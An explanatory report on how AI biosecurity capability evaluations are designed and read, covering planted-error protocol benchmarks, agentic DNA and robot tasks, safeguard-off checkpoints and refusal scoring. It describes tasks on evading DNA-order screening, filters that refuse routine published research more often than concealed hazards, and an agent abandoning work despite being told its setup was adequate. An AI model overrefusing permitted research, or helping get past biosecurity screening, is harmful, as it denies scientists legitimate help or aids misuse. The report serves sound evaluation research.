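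Ho and Berg doubt that these planted errors resemble the ones that occur in real laboratories. They also point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so they would not need an AI to find a mistake that a question writer had inserted. They might need help if the experiment failed even with the right protocol, perhaps because of a contaminated ingredient or a badly calibrated machine. A model that had memorised the original protocol could also find the altered step by comparing the two versions, without understanding why the experiment failed.

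LAB-Bench was meant to measure how useful AI is to biologists, and AI developers adopted parts of it as evidence about misuse. ProtocolQA, one of its parts, was very difficult for models when it came out. Models have since come close to the maximum score or passed human performance on several parts of the benchmark.

Laurent and colleagues built LABBench2 as the successor to LAB-Bench. They concede that the original used multiple choice to make grading easier and framed some tasks unrealistically. The new benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks, including 125 in ProtocolQA2, which requires open-ended answers about longer protocols. Some of these tasks ask the model to find an error planted in a complete document. The error must cause a clear failure, and the prompt asks for only one important error because models otherwise tend to suggest several. Some of the protocols are unpublished, so a model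 is less likely to have memorised them and an attacker could not look them up.

Current models' accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower on LABBench2 than on comparable parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic contexts. But they also wrote many new questions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of format and content.

Another part of LABBench2 isolates the effect better. Models answered questions about figures and tables from scientific papers under three conditions: with an image of the figure or table, with the whole paper, or with neither, so that they had to find the paper themselves. Scores were highest with the image, lower with the whole paper, and lowest when models had to find the paper. When the evaluator withholds the image, a question that tests whether a model can read a graph also tests whether it can search documents.

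ProtocolQA2 still relies on planted errors. BenchBench-Protocol, a benchmark from the laboratory software company Benchling, takes its questions from changes that scientists actually made to published protocols. *K-Bench* (2026) uses the whole range of requests that scientists send to an AI agent. *K-Bench* acknowledges that both designs gain realism but lose a clean answer key. For example, a scientist may have changed a protocol to suit one laboratory's equipment, and another change might have worked equally well.

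These newer benchmarks represent ordinary research better than ProtocolQA did, but they may not be better tests of misuse, since an attacker may need different help than a working scientist does.

### How much the format matters

Meta tested four openly available models on several biology benchmarks with different formats, including WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy covers laboratory work with low-risk substitutes for dangerous agents. It has 200 questions with one correct option and 100 with several. To pass a question with several correct options, a model must select all of them. In BioLP-Bench, models must identify the mistake in a protocol that would ruin the experiment and describe it in their own words, while ignoring harmless changes.

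| Model | WMDP-Bio (one correct option) | BioKnowledge Proxy (one correct option) | BioKnowledge Proxy (several correct options) | BioLP-Bench (open answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 71.8% | 40.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 71.1% | 35.2% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 76.5% | 42.2% | 25.0% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 69.5% | 28.7% | 17.7% |

The questions differ as well as the formats, so the whole drop from left to right can't be due to format. But format could still have a large effect. Suppose a question contains five true-or-false statements, and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will judge all five correctly only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Guessing also helps much less than on a four-choice question, because there are 32 ways to mark five statements true or false. A model that knows the answers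 to 60% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%.

The ranking of models also depends on the benchmark. Code World Model scored about five percentage points below Qwen3-Coder on WMDP-Bio and about five points above it on BioLP-Bench, and Meta's margins of error do not overlap on either benchmark. If both benchmarks measured the same biological ability and differed only in difficulty, the same model should have scored higher on both. A developer that published only one of these results would mislead readers about which model knew more.

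### From a threat model to a question

An evaluator can also start with the threat and work towards the questions. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) does this for attacks using bacteria. Its "task-query architecture" divides an attack into broad categories of activity, smaller elements, and specific tasks. Each task has queries, the questions someone might need to answer to complete it. Prompts, the exact words the evaluator gives the model, come later.

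The same method would work for a school bread stall. The category might be baking, the element might be preparing the dough, and the task might be checking that the yeast is alive. One query would be "How can I tell whether old yeast still works?", and an evaluator could turn it into several prompts. A reader could then trace a wrong answer to the part of the project it affected.

Ten biosecurity experts helped define nine categories and 27 elements, then identified 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 queries for those tasks. The non-experts took part because an inexperienced attacker would ask different questions from a trained one. The researchers then removed queries that were duplicates, unclear, about terrorism in general, or easy to answer without AI, which left 1,361.

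Ackerman and colleagues argue that scores on large collections of unconnected questions can be misleading. A model might fail 75% of a benchmark and still answer the 25% that together explain one important task. Many questions may also depend on the same underlying fact, so learning that fact could raise the score far more than it raises the risk.

They give an example with 100 questions in ten equal groups. One model answers 40 questions correctly, four in each group. Another answers 50 correctly, all of them in five groups. The second model has the higher total, but it may be less useful to a person who needs help in one of the groups where it fails. It would be much more useful to a person who needs complete answers in one of the other five. The total score doesn't show how a model's correct answers are spread across the groups.

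With the easily searchable queries filtered out, a score on the eventual benchmark would better reflect what AI adds to ordinary search tools, but it would be less useful for judging how much of the whole project the AI could explain. The researchers also plan to check the final prompts against ordinary search tools, to keep the focus on what AI adds.

The 2025 paper describes how the researchers built the architecture but does not test any models with it. So far, the case for the architecture's validity rests on expert judgement that its tasks and queries cover the threat. As far as the researchers know, nobody involved has planned or carried out a biological attack, and they accept that a real attacker might find a route they had not imagined. The project also leaves out viruses, automated laboratories and specialised biological AI models. The researchers recommend combining benchmarks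 with red-teaming, partly to compensate for such gaps.

Only vetted users can see the full list of tasks, because the tasks, listed in order, could serve as a blueprint for an attack. Outside readers can examine the method and the broad categories, but most can't check whether the tasks are the right ones.

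## Testing agents on multi-step work

A written question has a fixed beginning and end, but anyone who tests an agent has to decide where the work starts and stops. In the earlier food-dye example, an AI agent could make the dilution by writing instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The evaluator could set out the tubes in advance and tell the agent what each one holds, or could give the agent a bottle of dye, a catalogue of equipment and a request for a weaker solution. Both are tests of "making a dilution with a robot", but the first leaves out many of the decisions a beginner would find hard.

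The evaluator also has to choose:

- what to supply, such as the robot's manual or a worked example
- which tools the agent can use, since an agent that can try its script in a simulator can correct mistakes before anyone sees them
- how much the prompt gives away ("make three tenfold dilutions" contains a plan that "make this 1,000 times weaker" does not)
- how to check the result, because a simulator can confirm that the robot would move the right volumes, but only a real run would reveal dye clinging to a pipette tip

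Readers can easily confuse three claims about the outcome. The first is that the agent made a correct dilution once. The second is that it does so reliably, perhaps 19 times out of 20, and still succeeds if someone mislabels a tube. The third is that it succeeds without an expert preparing the task, so a beginner who has just unpacked the robot would get a correct dilution.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. An agent could succeed every time on a bench that an expert had set up and still be useless to a beginner. A single success could matter a great deal to someone who has the resources for many attempts and can recognize the one that worked, but a beginner often can't tell which attempts worked.

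### ABC-Bench

SecureBio and Active Site published *ABC-Bench*, short for Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, in June 2026. Major AI developers had already used its tasks to test their models. The team behind it set out seven principles for agentic tests in biosecurity. Such tests should:

1. measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, while revealing as little dangerous information as possible
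2. test the AI as an agent, with the sorts of tools that people now give it
3. cover a variety of abilities between them
4. follow the steps of a route to harm, so that the results together indicate whether an agent could complete it
5. use objective scoring that other people can reproduce, preferably by a program
6. run fast enough to keep up with new models
7. include precisely specified human baselines

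Automatic scoring works best when the agent produces a file that a program can check, as it does in all three ABC-Bench tasks. In one, the agent divides a DNA sequence into fragments that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. In another, it writes a script that makes a liquid-handling robot join DNA fragments. The third concerns getting past the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. The tasks correspond to only some of the steps on a possible route to a hazardous sequence.

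The agents could run code on every task, and for the robot task they could also search the web and try their scripts in a simulator. A program checked each submission against several criteria and gave partial credit. The team ran eight models ten times on each task, at the highest reasoning setting available. The table gives average scores for two of the tasks, where 1.00 is a perfect score.

| Model | DNA fragments | Share of fragment attempts refused | Robot script |
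|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 52% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 28% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 1% | 0.73 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | – | 0.20 |

The averages leave out refused attempts, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score for DNA fragments covers fewer than half of its attempts. Models generally did worse on the screening task, which has no published procedure, and three of them refused it every time. The team concluded that models apply established methods well but are weaker when they have to invent something.

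An average can also hide unreliable performance. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.51 on the robot task over ten runs, with a standard error of 0.14. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard error that large means the runs varied about as much as they could, so the model must have done very well on some and failed almost completely on others.

#### The experts

For the human baseline, the team recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They could use the internet but not AI, and the team checked this partly through screenshots of their work. The biologists spent 175 hours on the tasks in total, and each task's baseline comes from nine to 13 people.

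The headline result is that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, though this can't apply to models that refused a task outright. On the fragment task, the median expert was not hard to beat. By the published percentiles, a perfect score put a model ahead of 11 of the 12 experts, so one expert must have had a perfect score too. Qwen3.5, with 0.76, was also ahead of 11 experts, but Kimi K2.5, with 0.75, was ahead of only seven, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. Those five scores account for the experts' entire average of 0.33, so the other seven experts, a majority, scored roughly zero.

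It seems unlikely that seven qualified biologists knew almost nothing about such a common technique. Even after correcting simple slips such as wrong indentation, the team found errors in both biology and programming. It suspects the coding format held the experts back. A biologist would normally do this job with a dedicated design program or by hand, but the test required Python code. The experts also had to write a program that would generate suitable fragments, whereas the agents submitted the fragments themselves. The team also thinks earlier feedback would have helped the experts divide their time better.

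Some differences favoured the experts. Their prompts were an earlier version with more hints about the biology. The team later removed those hints for the models because newer models did better without them. The team also revised the robot task after the experts had finished, and gave the agents a copy of a manual that the experts could find online but the agents couldn't download.

The baseline is good evidence that, when the work is posed as a coding problem, these agents can outperform many biologists who program. The result might have been different if the experts had used their normal tools, and the team recommends making that comparison.

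### Checking the output in a laboratory

A simulator can check a robot's movements but not whether the DNA would join. To test that, the ABC-Bench team used a real robot to run scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model not among the eight in the main results.

A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's deck, and the location of each ingredient. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. If the robot's software rejected the script, the assistant passed on the exact error message and asked for a revision. Most errors involved the wrong name for a piece of equipment or a wrong command, and the model consistently fixed them after seeing one message. In all three attempts, the finished script ran without further changes, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had joined correctly.

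The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. The team's explanation is that in simulation the model did not always check its work thoroughly before submitting, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors to it until the script ran. The laboratory runs had a more convincing endpoint, but the model also had more help reaching it. A beginner might have managed to pass on the errors, since this didn't require understanding them, but somebody still had to choose the kit and prepare the robot.

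Three successes out of three show that the model can do this, but they are weak evidence of reliability, because a method that works half the time would produce the same result one time in eight. The kit also came with test DNA, which the supplier includes because it should join correctly. Unfamiliar DNA might cause problems that don't trigger an error message.

#### DNA from a benchtop machine

In *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (February 2026), Brady, Lee and colleagues at RAND combined simulation with a laboratory check. The study concerns benchtop DNA synthesisers, which make short strands of DNA in the user's own laboratory. RAND tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), an account of the study. Each model ran in a ReAct scaffold, a common design in which a model alternates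 between reasoning and using tools.

The agents had access to simulated controls for one synthesiser. They had to recognise that they needed to build a gene from short strands, then design strands that would fit together. One target was the gene for a harmless protein that glows green. The other came from a virus, and several models refused to work on it.

All eight models designed coherent DNA segments in some attempts, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), a short summary. Models released before GPT-5 consistently overlooked one small step needed for the strands to join. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every scoring criterion, including expert review.

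A pass-or-fail score doesn't measure how much a model's mistake would matter to different users. A few lines of code would have corrected the older models' mistake, so an experienced biologist might have found those models nearly as useful as the newer ones. A beginner might have ordered the strands and never found out why they didn't work.

RAND also tested a design for the harmless protein in a laboratory. An agent running OpenAI's o3 had designed the DNA and written the laboratory instructions, which needed only minor changes. Researchers made the DNA and put it into bacteria, which glowed green. The experiment shows that an o3 agent could produce a working design. But o3 was one of the models that tended to overlook the crucial step, so someone who saw only this result would have overestimated how often the agent produced one.

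The study covered only one way of joining the strands. RAND chose the plasmids (small rings of DNA that can carry a gene into bacteria) in advance, so the study can't show whether the agents would have chosen well. That choice is routine for a molecular biologist but not for a beginner. The study also couldn't measure what a person and an agent might achieve together.

#### Experiments that the AI runs itself

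In the RAND and ABC-Bench studies, researchers used laboratory work to check an almost finished product, but laboratory work can also be part of the task. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston and asked it to lower the cost of making a harmless fluorescent protein. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost of $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 an academic group had recently achieved.

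The saving depends heavily on what the result is compared with. R&D World pointed out that the same academic group had cut the cost to as little as $36 per gram with different equipment and extra oxygen. The result also covers only one protein in one production system, and it comes from a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed. Even when a laboratory has measured what an AI-designed experiment produced, evaluators still have to decide what counts as a good result.

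### Repeating the task and changing the inputs

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability more directly by giving an agent the same tasks under worse conditions. The benchmark has ten tasks from bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. A typical task is to find which genes are more active in one set of samples than in another. The agent gets a goal and the data files, then has to choose software, run it in the right order and produce a table of results.

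With clean files and simple prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps, three other models completed more than 90%, and the best openly available model completed 82.5%. Another AI model graded the work. Its instructions were to prioritize evidence of completed steps over numerical accuracy, so an agent could get a high completion score with a table full of wrong numbers.

The researchers then tested GPT-5.2 in three harder versions of each task.

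- **Corrupted data:** They damaged some of the input files. The agent noticed in seven of the ten tasks, but in at least four of those seven it tried to carry on regardless. In one of the other three, it used scrambled information about the samples and produced incorrect results.
- **Decoy files:** They added files that the agent should have ignored. It wrongly used them in two tasks. In one of these, it loaded every file whose name had a certain ending and so included the wrong organism in its analysis.
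- **Padded prompts:** They added text that was on the same topic but unnecessary. Completion fell by an average of 28 percentage points.

The last average combines very different results. Completion fell by 100 points on three tasks, fell by 20 points or less on three others, stayed the same on three and rose by 75 points on one. Unnecessary text is unlikely to have made that task so much easier. Fa and colleagues, who call the results suggestive, ran each altered task only once, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

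They also ran most of the original tasks four times without changing anything. When they compared lists from two runs, such as lists of genes, on average only 43% of all the items appeared in both. Some of this variation is legitimate, because two competent analysts can make different choices and reach different conclusions from the same data. But agreement ranged from perfect on two tasks to almost none on others, and a completion score doesn't show that range.

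Fa and colleagues conclude that judging an agent by whether it finishes a task "can substantially overestimate reliability". A novice is also less likely than a specialist to notice an error such as the wrong organism.

#### Ten attempts with biological software

RAND's June 2026 study of seven agents using biological software found a similar difference between ability and consistency. Lee and colleagues gave the agents two programs. One scores mutations in viral proteins, and the agents had to reproduce and combine some of its calculations. The other generates new proteins, and the agents had to redesign an existing protein while preserving the parts it needs to function. Each agent had ten attempts of up to four hours at each version of a task.

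Many agents succeeded on most of their attempts at the scoring task, although two models refused so often that the researchers couldn't assess them properly. On the design task, the strongest models met every criterion on some attempts but not others. Failures often came from one small mistake in otherwise sensible work. For example, one model repeatedly submitted proteins of the wrong length because it hadn't allowed for gaps in a data file. Another, Grok 4.3, often abandoned the design program because the computer had no graphics processors, even though it had been told that the computer was adequate.

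A person could have corrected Grok with a single message. Lee and colleagues think users who asked questions and checked the work could probably have prevented many of the failures on the scoring task, even if they had never used the software. If so, a test in which the agent works alone may underestimate what it could do for a careful user. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and a newcomer would find some mistakes harder to notice than Grok's.

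### What experts prepare in advance

In all of these studies, experts had done part of the work before the agent started. Lee and colleagues chose the two programs and put the code on the agents' computers. For the scoring task, they supplied the paper that introduced the program and let the agents use data that would have taken a lot of computing to generate. For the design task, they left in a tutorial that used the same kind of fluorescent protein as one of the two targets. But they also made the scoring task harder by removing tables of results from the paper so that the agents couldn't copy the answers.

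The researchers chose the software, and another part of the study shows how much that can matter. They asked the agents 61 questions about which program would suit a given purpose, both as open questions and with 53 options. Many models scored around 80% when the question described what the program should do, but scores were mostly between about 30% and 70% when it described a biological goal and the agent had to work out what sort of program would help. Refusals caused part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the added context may not explain the whole drop. Still, an agent that can operate a program may be less good at recognising when to use it.

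Lee and colleagues also decided where the design task would end. In a real project, a scientist would generate many candidate proteins, use software to discard the poor ones, and test the rest in a laboratory. To keep the agents from spending hours on this process, the researchers told them to give only a demonstration. The score depends on whether an agent used the right functions and produced a protein that met some basic requirements. Several designs for the fluorescent protein had a predicted shape close to the original's, but nobody made the proteins to test whether they would glow.

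The openly available models did about as well on this task as the best closed ones, but the task was too simple to reveal differences in how well the best models design proteins.

#### How much the prompt reveals

To test the effect of the prompt, Lee and colleagues wrote several versions with increasing biological detail, imitating users with increasing expertise. For the fluorescent protein, the shortest version gave the goal and identified the starting protein. The longest also listed the parts that the agent had to leave unchanged.

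With the shorter prompts, agents often preserved only some of the parts that the protein needs to glow. With the complete list, nearly all successful attempts preserved all of them. The two results are evidence of different abilities, because working out which parts matter takes biological knowledge, and an agent with the list only has to follow it. If a report gave the second result without describing the prompt, a reader might credit the agent with knowledge that the researchers had supplied.

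More detail in the prompt did not always help. For a more complicated viral protein, performance got worse as the prompts got longer. The most common mistake was to take the data from one file and overlook a more complete source elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the extra details, which described the protein's structure, drew the agents' attention to the incomplete file. On the scoring task, extra detail had no consistent effect, probably because it described the program's general purpose, while the agents were failing on small practical points.

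An expert's prompt therefore doesn't always get the most out of an agent, and an evaluator can't assume that a novice would get less. In ABC-Bench, newer models also improved after the developers removed hints. Trying several prompts is safer than guessing which will work best.

#### Tools that the agent makes

A fixed set of tools can also make an agent look less capable than it is, because an agent that writes code may be able to alter a program that doesn't quite suit its purpose, or write a new one. A test that supplies a working program and asks the agent to run it doesn't measure these abilities. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers privately test whether their agents could create risks by modifying and creating biological tools as well as by using them.

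To find out whether an agent works without expert preparation, evaluators would have to leave more of the preparation to non-experts. A novice could describe a harmless goal in their own words, and the agent could then look for suitable software and data, install what it needed and decide when it had finished. The test would be harder to score, because agents might take different routes, and a failure could result from a mistake by the novice or the agent, or from a broken download. Lee and colleagues' prompts are a step in this direction, but researchers who knew the software wrote all of them, including the ones meant to imitate a beginner.

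## Which version of the system was tested

Besides writing the prompt, an evaluator has to choose a version of the model, decide whether its safeguards are on, and set its tools, scaffold, reasoning setting and budget. The right combination depends on whether the evaluator wants to know the most the model can do, what the public product does for an ordinary user, or what a determined attacker could get out of it.

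| Setting | What can the model do? | What will the public product do? | What could a determined attacker obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (saved version of the model) | The most capable version | The released version | The released version, plus any retraining the attacker could manage |
| Safeguards | Off | On | On, with skilled testers trying to defeat them |
| Prompt | Rewritten after studying failures | An ordinary user's wording | Whatever a persistent user would arrive at |
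| Reasoning effort | Highest | Default | Highest the attacker could pay for |
| Tools | Whichever help most | Those in the product | Those in the product, plus any the attacker could add |
| Scaffold | The best available | The product's own | The best that is public or that the attacker could build |
| Time and tokens | Until scores stop rising | A typical session | What the attacker could afford |

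(Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers use them to measure how much work it does.)

The last column is the hardest to test because it depends on the attacker. Someone using a public chatbot has to get past its safeguards, while someone who downloads an openly available model can retrain it to remove them. Evaluators often test a model with its safeguards off and treat the result as the worst case, which assumes that every safeguard fails.

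### Checkpoints and safeguards

Developers usually test several checkpoints, or snapshots, of a model before releasing it. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots, including the final one. Some were "helpful-only" versions, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful requests. Anthropic reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved on each test. This suits an evaluation of what the model can do, but the best scores may come from different snapshots, so perhaps no single version could have matched them all. Taking the highest of several scores also favours lucky runs, so it can overestimate capability, though this is safer than underestimating it when a developer is trying to rule a capability out.

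Anthropic's trials with human participants took longer, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot for them. It compared the snapshots on automated tests and was confident that the earlier one was about as capable as the released model in the ways that matter for risk. Applying the trial results to the released model also relies on that comparison.

Scores in a single model report can come from different versions of the system. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes agent tests run without the extra safeguards that protect the public product. A test of covert influence campaigns used a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training.

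SecureBio's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, shows why it helps to test one checkpoint under several sets of safeguards. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio had variants with full production safeguards, a variant with the biological filters around the model switched off, and a variant with neither those filters nor the model's own biological safeguards. The variant with only the filters switched off shows what protection remains if they fail.

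One test covered getting past the screening of DNA orders. The production variants refused every request, but an early variant without the filters rarely refused, even though earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A tester with access only to the production system would have seen only refusals, and would not have known that they depended almost entirely on the filters.

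Developers also release one model under different names with different safeguards. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with more permissive safeguards in Mythos, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a similar case, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it works) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model at the time. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Someone who saw only the percentages of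 correct answers might think that OpenAI had taught the new model more biology, although the two models reportedly have the same weights.

A product's behaviour can also change after release. SecureBio now regularly runs its BioTIER benchmark, which measures whether models refuse hazardous biology prompts and answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models changed little between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A refusal rate in a model report describes the product at launch, so it may be out of date within weeks.

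### Bringing out what a system can do

Under-elicitation occurs when a test shows less than the system can do. To avoid it, Anthropic's evaluators studied Opus 4.6's failures on the automated tests and rewrote the prompts to address them. They gave it search tools for knowledge questions and specialised software for agentic tasks, and in most tests they let it reason at length before answering. Few ordinary users would do all this. A persistent attacker might do some of it, but would not have the evaluators' answer key to show which changes had helped.

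#### Standing instructions

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested how often 19 models refused requests for help with protein design. They used one short, neutral system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) for the main study, then tried four other wordings on five of the models with a sample of 36 requests. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points between wordings. The rates of the other three models, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, so a refusal rate for any of these three is hard to interpret without knowing the system prompt.

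#### Tools and reasoning effort

When a model can search the web, a test of its knowledge may instead measure what it can find. In October 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio, a test that SecureBio had run, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that the original run had web search switched on, while the comparison models had run without it. The original comparison therefore credited the model with a small advantage, 2.4 points, that came from the search tool.

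Evaluators can instead choose questions that a search can't answer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public.

Evaluators often use maximum reasoning effort when they want to measure capability. OpenAI's results for GPT-Rosalind-6 on ordinary life-science work come from the largest reasoning budget it had tried, and it ran its genomics test on a different configuration from the one customers get. A customer who kept the default setting might see worse results.

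#### The scaffold

In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested models under more than one scaffold. Their benchmark, built by the company LatchBio, has 111 tasks in which an agent uses experimental data to work out what a virus, bacterium or toxin does. They tested 22 pairings of a model with a scaffold and ran every task three times with each, for 7,326 runs in total. Every model used its maximum reasoning effort and had no internet access.

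On the tasks it attempted, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 50% of the time in Claude Code (Anthropic's own scaffold), 45% in the Mini-SWE-Agent scaffold and 43% in the PI scaffold. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45% in PI and only 37% in Claude Code, so Anthropic's scaffold was not always the best for its models. An evaluator who tried only one scaffold could therefore have underestimated either model.

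The effect can be much larger. In a test outside biology, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make code run faster. With a new scaffold, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup, more than twice its result with the standard one. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark only with the new scaffold. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were partly responsible for limiting the model's performance.

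The software can affect even a test with human users. Teams of biologists who used Claude Mythos 5.2 in a research exercise reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic thought might be due to particular products and tools rather than the model.

#### Time and token budgets

Agents often do better if they can work for longer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cybersecurity, where researchers let agents attack a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the top of that range, so a model that never completes the attack with 100 million tokens might do so with more. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a capability threshold without a stated budget is in effect more permissive for anyone who can afford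 a larger one.

The example also suggests how to look for under-elicitation, although nobody can prove that elicitation was complete. If doubling the budget or trying another scaffold no longer raises the score, the evaluators may be close to the model's limit. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### How to count a refusal

In BioSecBench-Function, the top-ranked system depended on how Wang and colleagues counted refusals. Opus 5 in Claude Code led at 50.3% when they excluded refusals. When they counted refusals as failures, it fell to 42.3%, and xAI's Grok 4.6 in the Grok Build scaffold led at 44.1%. The answers were the same in both calculations, but the ranking changed because Opus 5 had refused 17% of its attempts and Grok only 0.6%.

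To illustrate the reversal with invented figures, suppose two systems each get 1,000 tasks. System A refuses 30% of them and succeeds on 50% of the rest. System B refuses 2% and succeeds on 45% of the rest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 300 | 20 |
| Correct | 350 | 441 |
| Wrong | 350 | 539 |
| Score with refusals left out | 50% | 45% |
| Score with refusals as failures | 35% | 44.1% |
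| Score with refusals as successes | 65% | 46.1% |

A score that counts refusals as failures measures how much successful work a user would get from the system as configured. Counting refusals as successes instead gives the highest score the system could have reached if it had refused nothing. Without refusals, System A would have scored between 35% and 65%, and System B between 44.1% and 46.1%, so the results don't show which is more capable. By the same calculation, Opus 5 would have scored between about 42% and 59%, and Grok 4.6 between about 44% and 45%.

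Wang and colleagues left refusals out of their main ranking. They argue that a model can show its ability only on tasks it attempts, and that counting refusals as failures would penalise it for its safeguards. Some of the tasks also come from dual-use research, where refusing may be the right response.

If refusals are left out of the score, systems that refuse different tasks are scored on different sets of tasks. For example, a model that succeeds on 70% of 60 easy tasks and 20% of 40 hard ones scores 50%. If a filter blocks 30 of the hard tasks, the same model succeeds on 44 of the remaining 70 and scores 63%, even though it is no better at biology.

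Something similar happened with Opus 4.8 on the 13 tasks about how easily a pathogen spreads. With refusals left out, it scored 100% in PI and 58% in Claude Code. In PI it had refused tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 38% in PI and 36% in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say no simple correction would fix it, because the size and direction of the effect vary between configurations. LatchBio recommends reporting capability and refusals separately.

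For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI used the ceiling, which counts every refusal as correct. This raised the model's score on the test of biological risk knowledge from 78.3% to 85.0%. The original score was just below the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of high capability. Using the ceiling is a cautious choice, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, so comparing them helps estimate how many of the refused questions Astra could have answered correctly. GPT-Rosalind-6's refusal rate was about 20 percentage points lower, and the share of all questions it answered correctly was 15 points higher, so it seems to have correctly answered around three-quarters of the questions that were no longer refused. The estimate is crude because OpenAI scored each model on its most frequent answer in 32 attempts. A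 direct test with the safeguards removed would be better, but outside evaluators usually need the developer's help to run one.

### What triggers a refusal

The model may decline a request because of its training, or a filter run by the provider may block the request or the answer. In BioSecBench-Function, filters produced every refusal by Anthropic's systems and nearly all of those by OpenAI's and Google's, while all nine refusals by xAI's systems came from the model. If a filter blocks a request before the model processes it, the refusal is not evidence of how well the model can recognise danger.

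*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) examined what triggers refusals. Its 61 "Routine" tasks are based on published research, and many contain alarming words. One involves designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as a scientist might when developing an antivenom. Its 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional requests that sound ordinary but conceal a hazard in the attached data, which an agent has to analyse to notice the hazard.

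Across the 16 configurations tested, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the Routine tasks more often than the Red-Team tasks. Filters caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend mainly on the wording of a request, not on the biology behind it. They note that systems that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. That alone is weak support, because systems that judged the biology well but differed in strictness could produce the same pattern. It is harder to explain why such systems would refuse published research more often than concealed hazards. However, the Routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and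 the researchers don't regard every refusal of one as a mistake.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task should be accepted, instead of asking them to do it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% before. They see promise in this approach, but filters blocked so many requests that few decisions were left to study. The change may also have made the models more likely to refuse tasks of any kind, since in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself now refused 20% of the Routine tasks.

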